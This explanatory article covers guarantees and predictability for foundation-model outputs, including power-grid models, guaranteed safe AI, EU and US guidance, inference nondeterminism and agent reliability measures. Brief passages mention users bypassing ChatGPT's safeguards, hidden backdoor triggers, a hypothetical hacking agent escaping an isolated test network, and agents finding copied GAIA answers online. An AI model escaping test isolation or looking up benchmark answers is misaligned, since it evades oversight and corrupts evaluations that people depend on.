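# Predicting the properties of foundation-model outputs from their inputs: why safety requires it and what can be proved or tested

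## What can be predicted about an output, and what a guarantee states

A foundation model is a large neural network that its developers train on broad data and that they or others adapt to many tasks. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) because they considered "language model" too narrow for models that also work on images and other data. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, are the best-known examples. People who rely on a foundation model for something important want to know some properties of its output in advance, such as whether it will respect a limit or come close to the best possible answer. How much they can know depends first of all on how the model produces the output.

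### From a prompt to a response

A language model's input and output are sequences of tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. For any sequence of tokens, the network computes a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, called the next-token distribution. One run of the network, called a forward pass, produces one such distribution. Researchers usually measure the computation a method requires in forward passes.

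*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works through one generation step with a toy vocabulary of three words. After "The dog chased", the scores are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". Softmax raises e to each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. The software around the network then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer sequence. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes this loop as continuing until a stop token is drawn or the text reaches a maximum length.

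Operators can change the distribution before the software draws a token. One way is to set the temperature, a number by which the software divides all scores before softmax. In the toy example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "cat" to about 0.86, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to about 0.50. Scores can't be divided by 0, so at a temperature of 0 software usually takes the highest-scoring token every time, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes. Two other common settings limit the candidates. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together exceed p. All these rules for getting from scores to a token are called decoding.

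The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt p and a response s that consists of the tokens t₁ to tₙ,

μ(s | p) = P(t₁ | p) × P(t₂ | p, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | p, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁).

Such products shrink fast. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 at every step, the most likely 100-token response has a probability of only about one in 38,000, so the model will hardly ever write the same 100 tokens twice.

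Some foundation models output numbers instead of text. *GridSFM* (Bhan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 15 million parameters, far fewer than most language models have. From a description of a power grid and the demand on it, the model computes control settings that specify how much power each generator should produce and at what voltage. It does this without random sampling. *DiffOPF* (2025) presents a numeric model that does sample, drawing whole generation plans from a probability distribution that depends on the demand.

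### Properties, and why they are easier to predict than outputs

It is rarely possible to predict the exact wording of sampled text, and often nobody wants to. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the example of a marketing speech. The people who ask for one hope for something original, even surprising, but they need to know beforehand whether it will follow their outline, avoid offensive content and persuade the audience.

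Each of these is a property, a statement about an output (or about an input and its output together) that is either true or false. φ(x, y) denotes the statement that output y has the property, given input x. A property can be highly predictable even when the output is not, because many outputs can share it. The probability that a response has the property is the sum of the probabilities of all responses that have it, and the probabilities of millions of very unlikely responses can add up to 0.999.

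Suppose a model proposes how much each power station on a grid should generate. The underlying problem, called optimal power flow, is to meet demand everywhere on the network at the lowest cost, within the limits of the generators and lines. Let x be the demand, g the proposed plan with output gᵢ for station i, and o the cheapest feasible plan, where feasible means satisfying every constraint. Three kinds of property matter here.

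**Constraint satisfaction.** No line is overloaded, meaning that |flowₖ(g, x)| ≤ capacityₖ for every line k. For text, the constraint may be, for example, that a reply parses as valid JSON, a common data format, or that it contains none of the private email addresses on a list. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses such a list of 3,294 addresses.

**Bounds.** A bound guarantees that no setting is off by more than a stated amount: |gᵢ − oᵢ| ≤ b for every station i, where b might be 5 megawatts. A bound on text needs a measurable quantity, such as the length of a reply or the error in an invoice total that the model extracts from a scanned page. The distance between a summary and "the right summary" is not defined in this way, because a text has many right summaries.

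An **optimality** guarantee states that the cost is within a given percentage of the lowest-cost feasible plan: C(g) ≤ (1 + ε) × C(o), where ε = 0.01 allows a cost up to one percent higher. The excess over C(o) is the optimality gap. Such a guarantee applies to text only where the text encodes a solution to a problem with an agreed score, such as a delivery route scored by length or a program scored by running time. Nobody has a score that ranks all possible versions of a letter of condolence or of the marketing speech. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* makes the wider point that a general-purpose model has no single task on which to maximise performance. One can train a second model to grade letters, but an optimality claim would then concern its grades rather than the quality of the letters.

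A model can do well on one kind of property and badly on another. *Benchmarking a Grid Foundation Model for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Kemabonta, Ombuki and Abdelnour, 2026) tested GridSFM on a synthetic grid the size of Texas. One version's plans had a median cost gap of only 0.44%, but 24.1% of them overloaded at least one line. A plan that violates a limit may be cheaper than any plan that satisfies it, which is why *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) sometimes reports a negative cost excess. A small cost gap therefore means little unless the plan is known to be feasible.

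### Four claims about one property

"The model does not overload lines" can mean at least four things, depending on what the claim covers. Here, f(x) denotes the output of a model that involves no sampling.

**Every input in a domain.** The input domain D is the set of inputs for which someone claims the property.

φ(x, f(x)) is true for every x in D.

This means that the plan overloads no line for any demand within the stated range. A proof of this claim is a worst-case guarantee, and a single counterexample refutes the claim. For language models, a claim that no response will ever break a rule is nearly always false. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so unless some tokens are removed, every string is a possible response, including every forbidden one. A claim over all prompts in a domain therefore has to allow a small probability of violation for each prompt.

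**A share of inputs drawn from a distribution.** Here Q is a distribution of inputs, for instance the demand patterns of an ordinary year.

Pr[φ(x, f(x))] ≥ 1 − ε, for x drawn from Q, with confidence 1 − α.

With ε = 0.01 and α = 0.05, this statistical guarantee means that the plan overloads no line on at least 99% of such demand patterns, and that the method behind this statement is wrong at most 5% of the time. The confidence term is needed because nobody can observe the whole distribution. Instead, a tester draws some inputs, counts the failures and computes an upper limit on the true failure rate.

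The worst case can be far worse than any case found by random sampling. Venzke and colleagues trained small networks on the power-station problem and drew 100,000 demand patterns for each grid. On a grid with 118 connection points, the largest line overload in the sample was 15.6 megawatts, but they proved that the largest possible overload in the domain was 510.8 megawatts (both figures are averages over five networks). The worst demand patterns lie at the edge of the domain, where random draws can easily miss them. Finding them by proof requires access to the weights and an analysis of the network's inner workings, whereas a statistical test requires only the ability to run the model.

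**A share of sampled responses to one prompt.** Now the prompt p stays the same and all the chance comes from sampling.

Pr[φ(p, s)] = the sum of μ(s | p) over all responses s that have the property ≥ 1 − ε.

This means that if the same prompt were sent many times, at least 99% of the responses would, in the long run, contain no address from the list. The sum has far too many terms to compute, so Wadhwa and colleagues compute lower and upper bounds that are sound, meaning that the true value is certain to lie between them, though they may be far apart. Sampling a thousand responses and counting those with no listed address would instead give an estimate with a confidence level. The same kind of claim can be made about a model that samples generation plans: at least 99% of the plans it draws for this hour's demand would, in the long run, overload no line.

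**This single input.** For one input x₀ and the output y₀ that the model gave for it,

φ(x₀, y₀) is true.

In words, this plan overloads no line for this demand. Anyone with a description of the grid can check that by computing the flows and comparing them with the limits, as Kemabonta and colleagues did for each plan in their test. The result is certain for this plan but doesn't show whether the next one will overload a line. Optimality is harder to check because it requires knowing the cost of the cheapest feasible plan, or at least a proven lower bound on it, and finding that is much of the work the model was supposed to save. Before the output exists, the best available statement about a single input is usually a probability. It can come, for instance, from an assessor, which is a separate model that predicts success from the request.

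A worst-case guarantee covers every input in its domain, while a claim about a share of inputs doesn't establish what happens on any particular one. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems with the same average performance, 62.5%. One fails mostly on winding roads, so a passenger can look at the map and decide whether to get in. Another fails in no recognisable pattern, so although its average over all journeys is the same, it doesn't allow a useful forecast for tomorrow's trip.

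One claim about probability can also contain another. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the probability of an acceptable response is below 0.9, and then estimate what share of a distribution of prompts is risky. Their bound for each prompt is certain, while their estimate of the share of risky prompts has a confidence level. A reader who sees only "95% confidence" could easily mistake it for the chance that a given response is safe.

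### What a guarantee depends on

Venzke and colleagues proved that their neural networks never overload a line in a grid with 57 connection points. This guarantee depends on four things, as does every other guarantee of this type.

A guarantee holds only over a specified set of inputs, called the input domain. In Venzke and colleagues' proof, each load on the grid could take any value between 60% and 100% of its maximum. They left out higher loads because these often made the problem impossible to solve. The proof also doesn't cover lower loads, such as 50% on a quiet night. Language models have no such natural range. The set of all prompts up to some length is well defined but too large to work with, so in practice the domain is a list of prompts or a procedure that generates them.

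A guarantee also covers a property only as someone has formalised it. The proof concerns line limits, but in the worst case the same networks exceeded a generator limit by 23.7 megawatts on average. The gap between the formal property and the intended one is usually larger for text. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so every evaluation needs a checker, a fixed program or classifier that decides whether a response has the property (they call it an oracle). For toxicity they use the Detoxify classifier with a threshold of 0.5, so an insult that Detoxify misses counts as non-toxic under the guarantee.

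A guarantee must also specify the exact system it covers. Further training changes the weights, so a proof about the old weights no longer applies. The decoding scheme is also part of the system. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines it as the map from scores to the distribution from which tokens are drawn, so two schemes on the same weights are two different random processes. The bounds of Wadhwa and colleagues hold only at temperature 1. Outsiders cannot always set or even inspect these details in a commercial model. According to OpenRouter, which resells access to models, Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature, top-p or top-k. According to an error message quoted by a user in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, token probabilities are unavailable for reasoning models. Tools are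 part of the system too. GridSFM alone and GridSFM with a conventional solver that repairs its plans are two systems, and a guarantee for one does not transfer to the other.

Finally, a guarantee states the assumptions it depends on. Venzke and colleagues assume that the grid's wiring stays the same, and they compute flows with a linear approximation that treats voltage levels as constant, so a line within its limit in the proof could exceed it in reality. Statistical guarantees assume that the inputs met in use come from the same distribution as the test inputs. If the distribution differs, which researchers call distribution shift, the stated rate is no longer justified. Bounds on response probabilities depend on assumptions about length. Wadhwa and colleagues stop at 32 tokens in their toxicity test, so their bound does not cover a response that turns abusive at its fortieth token.

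## Why consequential uses require it

When a wrong output can injure people or do irreversible damage, a designer most needs to know the conditions under which the model fails, because a designer can guard only against failures whose conditions someone has identified. A test showing that a model is right 99% of the time does not identify the conditions that produce the other 1% of outputs.

### Where a model fails

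Two models that plan a power grid's electricity generation might each overload a line on 1% of inputs. One does so only when demand is above 95% of its yearly peak, while the other does so on inputs that have nothing recognisable in common.

Suppose demand is above that level for 2% of the year, or about 175 hours. The grid operator can then use a conventional solver during those hours and approve the model that fails at peak demand for use during the rest of the year. The rule depends only on the demand forecast, so the operator can apply it before the model runs. This keeps the model's failures from reaching the grid without making the model more accurate.

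The operator can't use such a rule with the scattered model, so they have to check every plan. This is computationally easy for line limits but not for optimality. A check could fail at any hour of the year, so the operator also needs a way to get a replacement plan at short notice.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes the general form of such a rule. Someone estimates the probability of harm for each input x and switches to the fallback if

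P(harm | x) > τ,

where τ is the highest acceptable risk. With the peak-failing model, demand alone shows which inputs could exceed τ. With the scattered model, the best available estimate is 1% for every input, so a τ of 0.1% rules out the model altogether and a τ of 2% lets every failure through.

Without a fallback, the peak-failing model may well be more dangerous, because all its failures come when the lines have the least spare capacity. The operator also needs evidence that the model fails only at peak. A proof could establish this for a mathematical model of the grid. Tests can show only that failures at other times are rarer than some rate, and showing that the rate is very low takes very many tests.

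Averages also hide differences in cost. Suppose 99 out of 100 overloads cause €1,000 worth of wear and the hundredth causes a blackout that costs €100 million. Blackouts then make up about 99.9% of the expected loss but follow only one plan in 10,000, so a random test of 1,000 plans would miss them about nine times out of ten. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Assured Autonomy*, call expected performance "a weak guide" for this reason. They cite a Waymo recall, disclosed in December 2025, over a software fault that could make its driverless cars pass stopped school buses. That situation is rare, but engineers can name it, test for it and write a rule about it.

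### What repetition does

A model that is right 99.9% of the time and makes a million decisions a day will make 1,000 wrong ones a day on average. To average only one a year, it would need an error rate of about one in 365 million. Small error rates are also a problem in long tasks. If a task needs 1,000 correct steps and each step has an independent 0.1% chance of failing, only about 37% of attempts will succeed.

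A second safeguard can greatly reduce errors. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that if two redundant components each fail at most once in n cases, and their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in n² cases. With n = 1,000, adding a checker would reduce the 1,000 daily errors to one. But independence is a strong assumption, because a checker trained on similar data may miss exactly the errors the model makes. Nobody can rule this out without knowing something about where each fails.

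If an automatic check catches all 1,000 wrong decisions but also flags 1% of the correct ones, human reviewers receive 10,990 alarms a day, and only 9% of them are real. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* warns that keeping a human in the loop may give a false sense of security, because people can't control a system effectively if they can't anticipate what it will do.

### What authorities ask for

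Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. The provider must declare their accuracy in the instructions for use. The article lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve robustness. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider sets in advance. Article 13 comes closest to the argument about conditions, because it requires the instructions to describe known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy. None of these articles requires a proof, and their duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI in products that other EU safety laws already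 cover, 2 August 2028.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), a concept paper without the force of law, covers systems that assist a human or work in a team with one. The agency asks applicants to define an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the component is meant to work. It also asks for quantified bounds, usually statistical, on generalisation, which here means how much worse the component may perform on new data than on its training data.

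*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the main guidance on using AI in operational technology, the computers that run dams, wastewater plants and traffic signals. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with eight other agencies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. The agencies conclude that systems such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because AI can be unreliable and can fabricate plausible data.

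For other uses of AI, CISA and its partners consider it vital that operators understand the states in which a system can fail to produce accurate results, including the expected rates of false alarms and missed problems and the ratio of false alarms to real ones. They recommend testing first on dedicated equipment, then on realistic non-production systems with real control hardware connected, and then in production. They also recommend that operators set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems and limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. The guidance is voluntary, and they do not ask for formal proof.

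The most detailed procedure is in the National Academies' *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025), a report on the use of foundation models by the US Department of Energy. For high-consequence settings such as grid operation or the control of a fusion experiment, it lays out the following stages:

1. The developers declare quantitative acceptance criteria for a specific task and operating regime.
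2. They run the model with a high-fidelity simulator and measure stability margins, constraint-violation rates and worst-case performance.
3. They connect it to the actual control hardware and test it again.
4. They run it in shadow mode, in which it receives live data and software logs its outputs, but nothing acts on them.
5. They give it control only if it has met the declared criteria.

Any change to the data, model, controller or operating range requires requalification. Each model also needs a reproducibility dossier that records its dataset history, the random seeds used in training, the hardware and software, and the exact code version. Without this record, nobody can be sure that the system in use is the one that passed the tests. The system must also have certified backup controllers that take over when an input or deadline check fails.

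The National Academies come close to asking for a worst-case guarantee. For control and protection functions with strict deadlines, the acceptance criteria must demonstrate that stability and protection margins hold across a specified set of disturbances, though the report doesn't require a proof. A model that fails validation in one regime may still work in others, or in an advisory role, so testing determines the conditions in which the model may be used as well as whether it passes.

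Staged testing also assumes that a model can't do harm during testing. Suppose a developer measures how well an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, can break into computers on an isolated practice network. If the developer has overlooked a connection between that network and the internet, the agent may attack a real company's computers before anyone has approved it for use. That would violate the property that the agent connects only to machines listed for its task. This property is easy to state but harder to enforce, because the isolation has to withstand the same skill that the test measures.

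### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues ask for more than any of these authorities. They argue that AI in safety-critical roles needs a quantitative safety guarantee, as aircraft and nuclear plants do, and that above some level of risk the developer should have to provide it. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better structural theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

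They argue against relying on tests alone because testers can find failures but can't show that none remain. Users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. A malicious developer could also plant a hidden trigger that is practically impossible to find without knowing it. Relying on test results also means assuming that the world stays as it was during testing. A driverless car may have driven a million miles safely, but other drivers could become more aggressive once they are used to it.

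Their alternative, guaranteed safe AI, has three components. For the power grid, they might look like this:

- The **world model** is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. It would contain the equations for power flow, the probability that a storm brings down a line, and ranges for quantities to which nobody can assign a probability.
- A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable, for example that the probability of a blackout in the next 24 hours is at most one in a million.
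- The **verifier** produces evidence that anyone can check, such as a proof, that a plan meets the specification according to the world model.

If W is the set of world models that the designers consider possible and y is the plan, the guarantee could take the form

P_w(blackout | y) ≤ 10⁻⁶ for every w in W.

This guarantee needs a world model because it relates an output to what happens afterwards, whereas most guarantees about neural networks relate an input to an output. The verifier can check the plan itself, so a very large language model could propose the plan without anyone having to understand how the network arrived at it. The designers would also monitor the system for signs that the world model is wrong. They would need a trustworthy backup, because switching off the controller of a moving car, for example, is not safe.

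In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the paper, proposes that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. The analogy supports a weaker requirement than proof, because drug regulators rely on statistical evidence from trials. Tegmark also describes a toy demonstration in which software extracted the algorithm from a neural network that had learned to add and wrote it as a Python program. A formal verification tool then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly. The proof applies to the program, so a user would have to run the program instead of the network to benefit from it.

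The largest practical attempt to build on these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started in 2024 to show that advanced AI can work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Its founders hoped that this would build a consensus to deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" that verify its outputs. ARIA (2025) said in an interview that it had cancelled a phase of machine-learning research shortly before applications closed because the organisers expected AI companies to develop many of the necessary capabilities anyway.

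In May 2026, the programme's current director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA has moved the £18 million intended for the cancelled research to tools that AI agents can use to write and check formal proofs. The programme's initial focus is now cybersecurity, and it is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects, with £22 million in total funding, on proofs for production-grade software and hardware. Much of this work verifies things that AI makes, such as code, which are far easier to specify than open-ended behaviour.

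### Can anyone specify the world, or harm?

Critics of the proposal object that a proof is about symbols. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he adds, nobody could collect accurate enough data about initial conditions to derive strong guarantees about the real world. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that proposals involving biology presuppose something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

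Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. A policy that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model then meets it in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this guaranteed probability is about 90% for 100 steps but 37% for 1,000. Someone has to estimate ε from observations, so the guarantee still depends on the assumption that the future resembles the data.

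They also reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least states them openly so that others can challenge them. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that a usable model exists for any given task. They add that an AI powerful enough to be dangerous must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that sufficiently accurate models are possible. But such a model might exist only inside the AI, in a form that no human can audit. They accept that accuracy and interpretability may conflict in models of human behaviour, and suggest specifying a range of possible behaviours instead of predicting one. A range wide enough to be safe may leave hardly any actions that the verifier can approve.

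*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a research priority and says that sound abstractions of physical laws remain hard to construct.

Some of the disagreement is about what "guarantee" means. The guarantee is relative to the world model, and operators would monitor the system in use to notice when that model no longer fits. This answers a critic who, in the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, objects that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. Martinez Suñe also rejects the charge that the approach promises a failure rate of 0%, since a specification can set a limit on the probability of harm.

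The other main objection is that many harms have no formal specification. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about borderline cases. Requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful would take a reliable way to read beliefs out of such a model, which nobody has.

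They suggest using narrower specifications where possible, such as rules about collisions for a driverless car or a limit on the toxicity of the molecules a drug-discovery system proposes. For concepts that are hard to define, they suggest formal logic with learned components, where a neural network decides, for example, whether something counts as an injury. The network's mistakes then carry over into what is proved.

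Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits are fundamental. He claims, among other things, that even simplified forms of semantic self-verification are NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. This rules out a fast general solution unless the P ≠ NP conjecture is false, but solvers often handle practical cases of NP-complete problems. For most uses of chatbots, the more immediate obstacle is the lack of a definition of harm, which a verifier needs before it can start.

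### Uses that need neither proof nor prediction

Many people use foundation models without any guarantee and lose little by it. Someone who asks for ten slogans can throw away nine. A mathematician who asks for a proof can check it with software, and a failed attempt wastes only time and computation. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that people use generative AI partly because its outputs are unpredictable, and that a system can be valuable even if it works only for some inputs. Dai and colleagues, who are sceptical of letting generative models control operations, agree that they work well for drafting, summarising and brainstorming.

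Not every serious use needs a proof. If a hospital's present method of sorting scans misses 2% of tumours and a model misses 1%, waiting for a proof about the model before using it could lead to avoidable deaths. Good statistical evidence from similar patients may be enough. Knowing which kinds of scan the model gets wrong would still help, because the hospital could send those to a radiologist.

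The need to predict a model's outputs depends on whether someone can catch a bad output before it does damage, and on how bad the damage would be. A careful reader is enough of a safeguard when a language model drafts the shift report for a control room, but not when the same model has authority to switch lines. CISA and its partners describe a similar division in current practice, with language models typically used on business networks and mostly smaller predictive models used closest to the machinery.

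## Why the same request can give different outputs

An operator who gets an acceptable output once can't assume that the same request will produce another. The software may sample different tokens, rounding errors may add up differently, or someone may have updated the model or its tools. Users also rarely phrase a request the same way twice, and rewording it can change the output substantially even when a person would see no difference in meaning.

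### Random draws

Much of the variation in generated text is deliberate. After "The dog chased", the toy model described earlier gives its three words probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. Two runs that sample from these probabilities choose the same word with a probability of 0.659² + 0.242² + 0.099², or about 50%. Otherwise, they choose different words, and each run generates the rest of its text from a different beginning.

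Operators can suppress this variation by reusing the seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws, or by setting the temperature to 0. These settings are not always available. When Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested recent commercial models for *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), they could not set the temperature of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Even when available, these settings don't guarantee identical outputs, because the scores from which the software chooses can differ slightly between runs.

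### Rounding and server load

Computers store fractions with a limited number of digits. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives the example of a format with three significant digits, in which 1,230 + 23.4 comes to 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Because the computer rounds after every addition, the order of the additions can change the result. In the standard format of most programming languages, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

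Thinking Machines, an AI company, found that it is mostly wrong to attribute varying outputs to the order in which a graphics processor's parallel cores finish, though this is a common explanation. A language model's forward pass normally contains no sums that add the cores' results in whatever order they finish, and multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor gives the same result to the last bit.

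The order in which a server adds numbers depends on how many requests it is processing at once. The server groups several users' requests into a batch. If the batch is large, each core can compute whole sums alone. If it is small, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds the parts, which changes the rounding. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which no user can see or control. The content of other users' requests has no effect. Servers with other kinds of processor have the same problem.

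Suppose the two leading tokens score 2.00 and 1.99. At temperature 0, the software picks the first. Many models compute in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which stores 1.99 as about 1.992. The next values it can represent are 2.00 and about 2.016, so if adding numbers in a different order raises the second score by two steps, the software picks the second token and the model continues from a different text. At temperature 1, if these were the only two tokens, the same change would only lower the probability of the first from 50.2% to 49.6%.

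Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. It got 80 different responses, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, so every response had the property "gives the right birthplace" even though the wording varied.

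The company's engineers then rewrote the operations that add up many numbers so that the order of additions no longer depends on the batch. In attention, which combines information from earlier tokens, the software splits each sum into pieces, and the engineers fixed the length of the pieces instead of the number of pieces. A sum over 1,000 entries is now split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is. With these changes, all 1,000 responses were identical.

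The deterministic software is slower. On a smaller Qwen3 model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the normal software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after the engineers improved its attention code. They had not put much effort into speed, so a better implementation might be faster. They released code with an example for vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, but the release lacks some of the changes needed for the fixed-length pieces in attention. People who run a model on their own machines can use this code, but customers of a commercial service depend on the provider. A different processor or software version can still produce a different response.

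Rounding also changes the probabilities a model samples from. In a training experiment, Thinking Machines compared the token probabilities computed by its training and sampling software. The KL divergence between them, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, stayed around 0.001 with occasional spikes. A bound on the probability of a response therefore strictly holds only for the arithmetic used to compute it.

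### Changes in wording and format

People who ask for the same thing use different words, line breaks and punctuation. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured how much formatting alone can affect a model's accuracy. They wrote rules that vary a prompt's capitalization, spacing, separators after labels such as "Passage", and numbering of answer options without changing the meaning of its instructions or solved examples. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they calculated the spread, which is the accuracy with the best format minus the accuracy with the worst.

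With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points and the largest was 76, for LLaMA-2-13B. Ten formats are a small sample of the possible ones, so the true spreads are probably larger. In a search over 320 formats, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. The effect remained with larger models, more solved examples and training to follow instructions.

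Formatting could change which model looked better. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in a second format 14% of the time. In about three quarters of these reversals, both results were statistically significant. Testing with a single format can therefore mislead someone choosing between models.

These models are old. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran them as agents on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task. The researchers defined prompt robustness as

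accuracy with paraphrases ÷ accuracy with the original wording,

with a maximum of 1. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website with the study's results, the agents' scores range from 0.76 to 0.96. At 0.76, an agent that solves 60% of the original tasks solves only about 46% of the reworded ones. A paraphrase may sometimes have changed what a task asked for, so the wording may not explain the whole loss.

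Most of the recent models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a customer-service agent has few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading has a limited effect. An agent with access to the whole web may start a different search and move further from the answer with every step.

The ratio also misses some changes. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten others it used to fail, its accuracy stays the same and its prompt robustness is 1. Sclar and colleagues' spread has the same weakness. Finding out whether a paraphrase would change a particular answer requires comparing the answers one by one.

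### Changes around the model

A provider can replace a model without changing its name, and an agent's tools, databases and documents change all the time. The same words from a user can therefore go to a different system, or to the same system as part of a different input. If a model answers questions from a company's documents, the documents it retrieves are part of its input, and a guarantee has to cover every version of them that the model might retrieve.

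Rabanser and colleagues imitated some of these changes. They made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and in a separate test they renamed data fields and changed date formats. Most agents lost little accuracy in either test, and the researchers were surprised that agents handled broken tools better than reworded requests. The study did not test larger changes, such as a new database structure or a new version of a tool's interface.

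During an audit, they found that one component missing from their own test software made the agent fail every task that involved an Excel file. They also found that in many cases the agent had visited a website that held a copy of the GAIA answers, and they blocked such sites. A model's score could thus rise or fall without any change to its weights or to the tasks.

Sending a request 100 times in one afternoon won't reveal such changes. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating the same tests at regular intervals. An operator who also records the versions of the model, tools and documents is more likely to find out why a result changed.

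### Agreement between runs

Two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in consistency. Suppose one agent always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100, while another has an independent 60% chance of solving each task on each attempt. Over five attempts, the first solves the same 60 tasks every time, while the second solves about 99 tasks at least once but only about eight every time.

Rabanser and colleagues point out that a system that fails on the same tasks every time is easier to debug and to use safely than one whose failures vary from run to run. The variable system can be more useful where a checker recognises correct answers and a failed attempt does no harm, since the operator can try again.

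To measure the difference, they ran every task five times and calculated

outcome consistency = the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. The Princeton website also reports how much the agents' actions and their use of resources varied. A score of 1 means no variation between runs for the consistency measures, and no loss of accuracy for the robustness measures.

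| Measure | What it compares | Lowest of 15 agents | Highest of 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Success or failure | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Trajectory consistency (distribution) | How often each type of action occurs | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Trajectory consistency (sequence) | The order of the actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Resource consistency | Use of resources such as money and time | 0.68 | 0.81 |
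| Fault robustness | Accuracy when tools fail | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Environment robustness | Accuracy when data formats change | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Prompt robustness | Accuracy with paraphrases | 0.76 | 0.96 |

An agent would have an outcome consistency of 0.87 if 80% of its tasks ended the same way in every run and one run in five ended differently on each of the rest. Its outcome consistency would be 0.55 if only 30% of its tasks ended the same way in every run and the rest varied as before.

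With only five runs, even an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run has an average outcome consistency of 0.2, because its runs sometimes agree by chance. The score also depends on accuracy. The least accurate agent, which solves 16.7% of tasks, scores 0.80, higher than most of the others, largely because it consistently fails most tasks. No agent with that accuracy can score below 0.44.

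An earlier version of the formula gave 0 to every task whose runs did not all agree, so the scores in Rabanser and colleagues' first preprint are too low. They corrected the formula before final publication.

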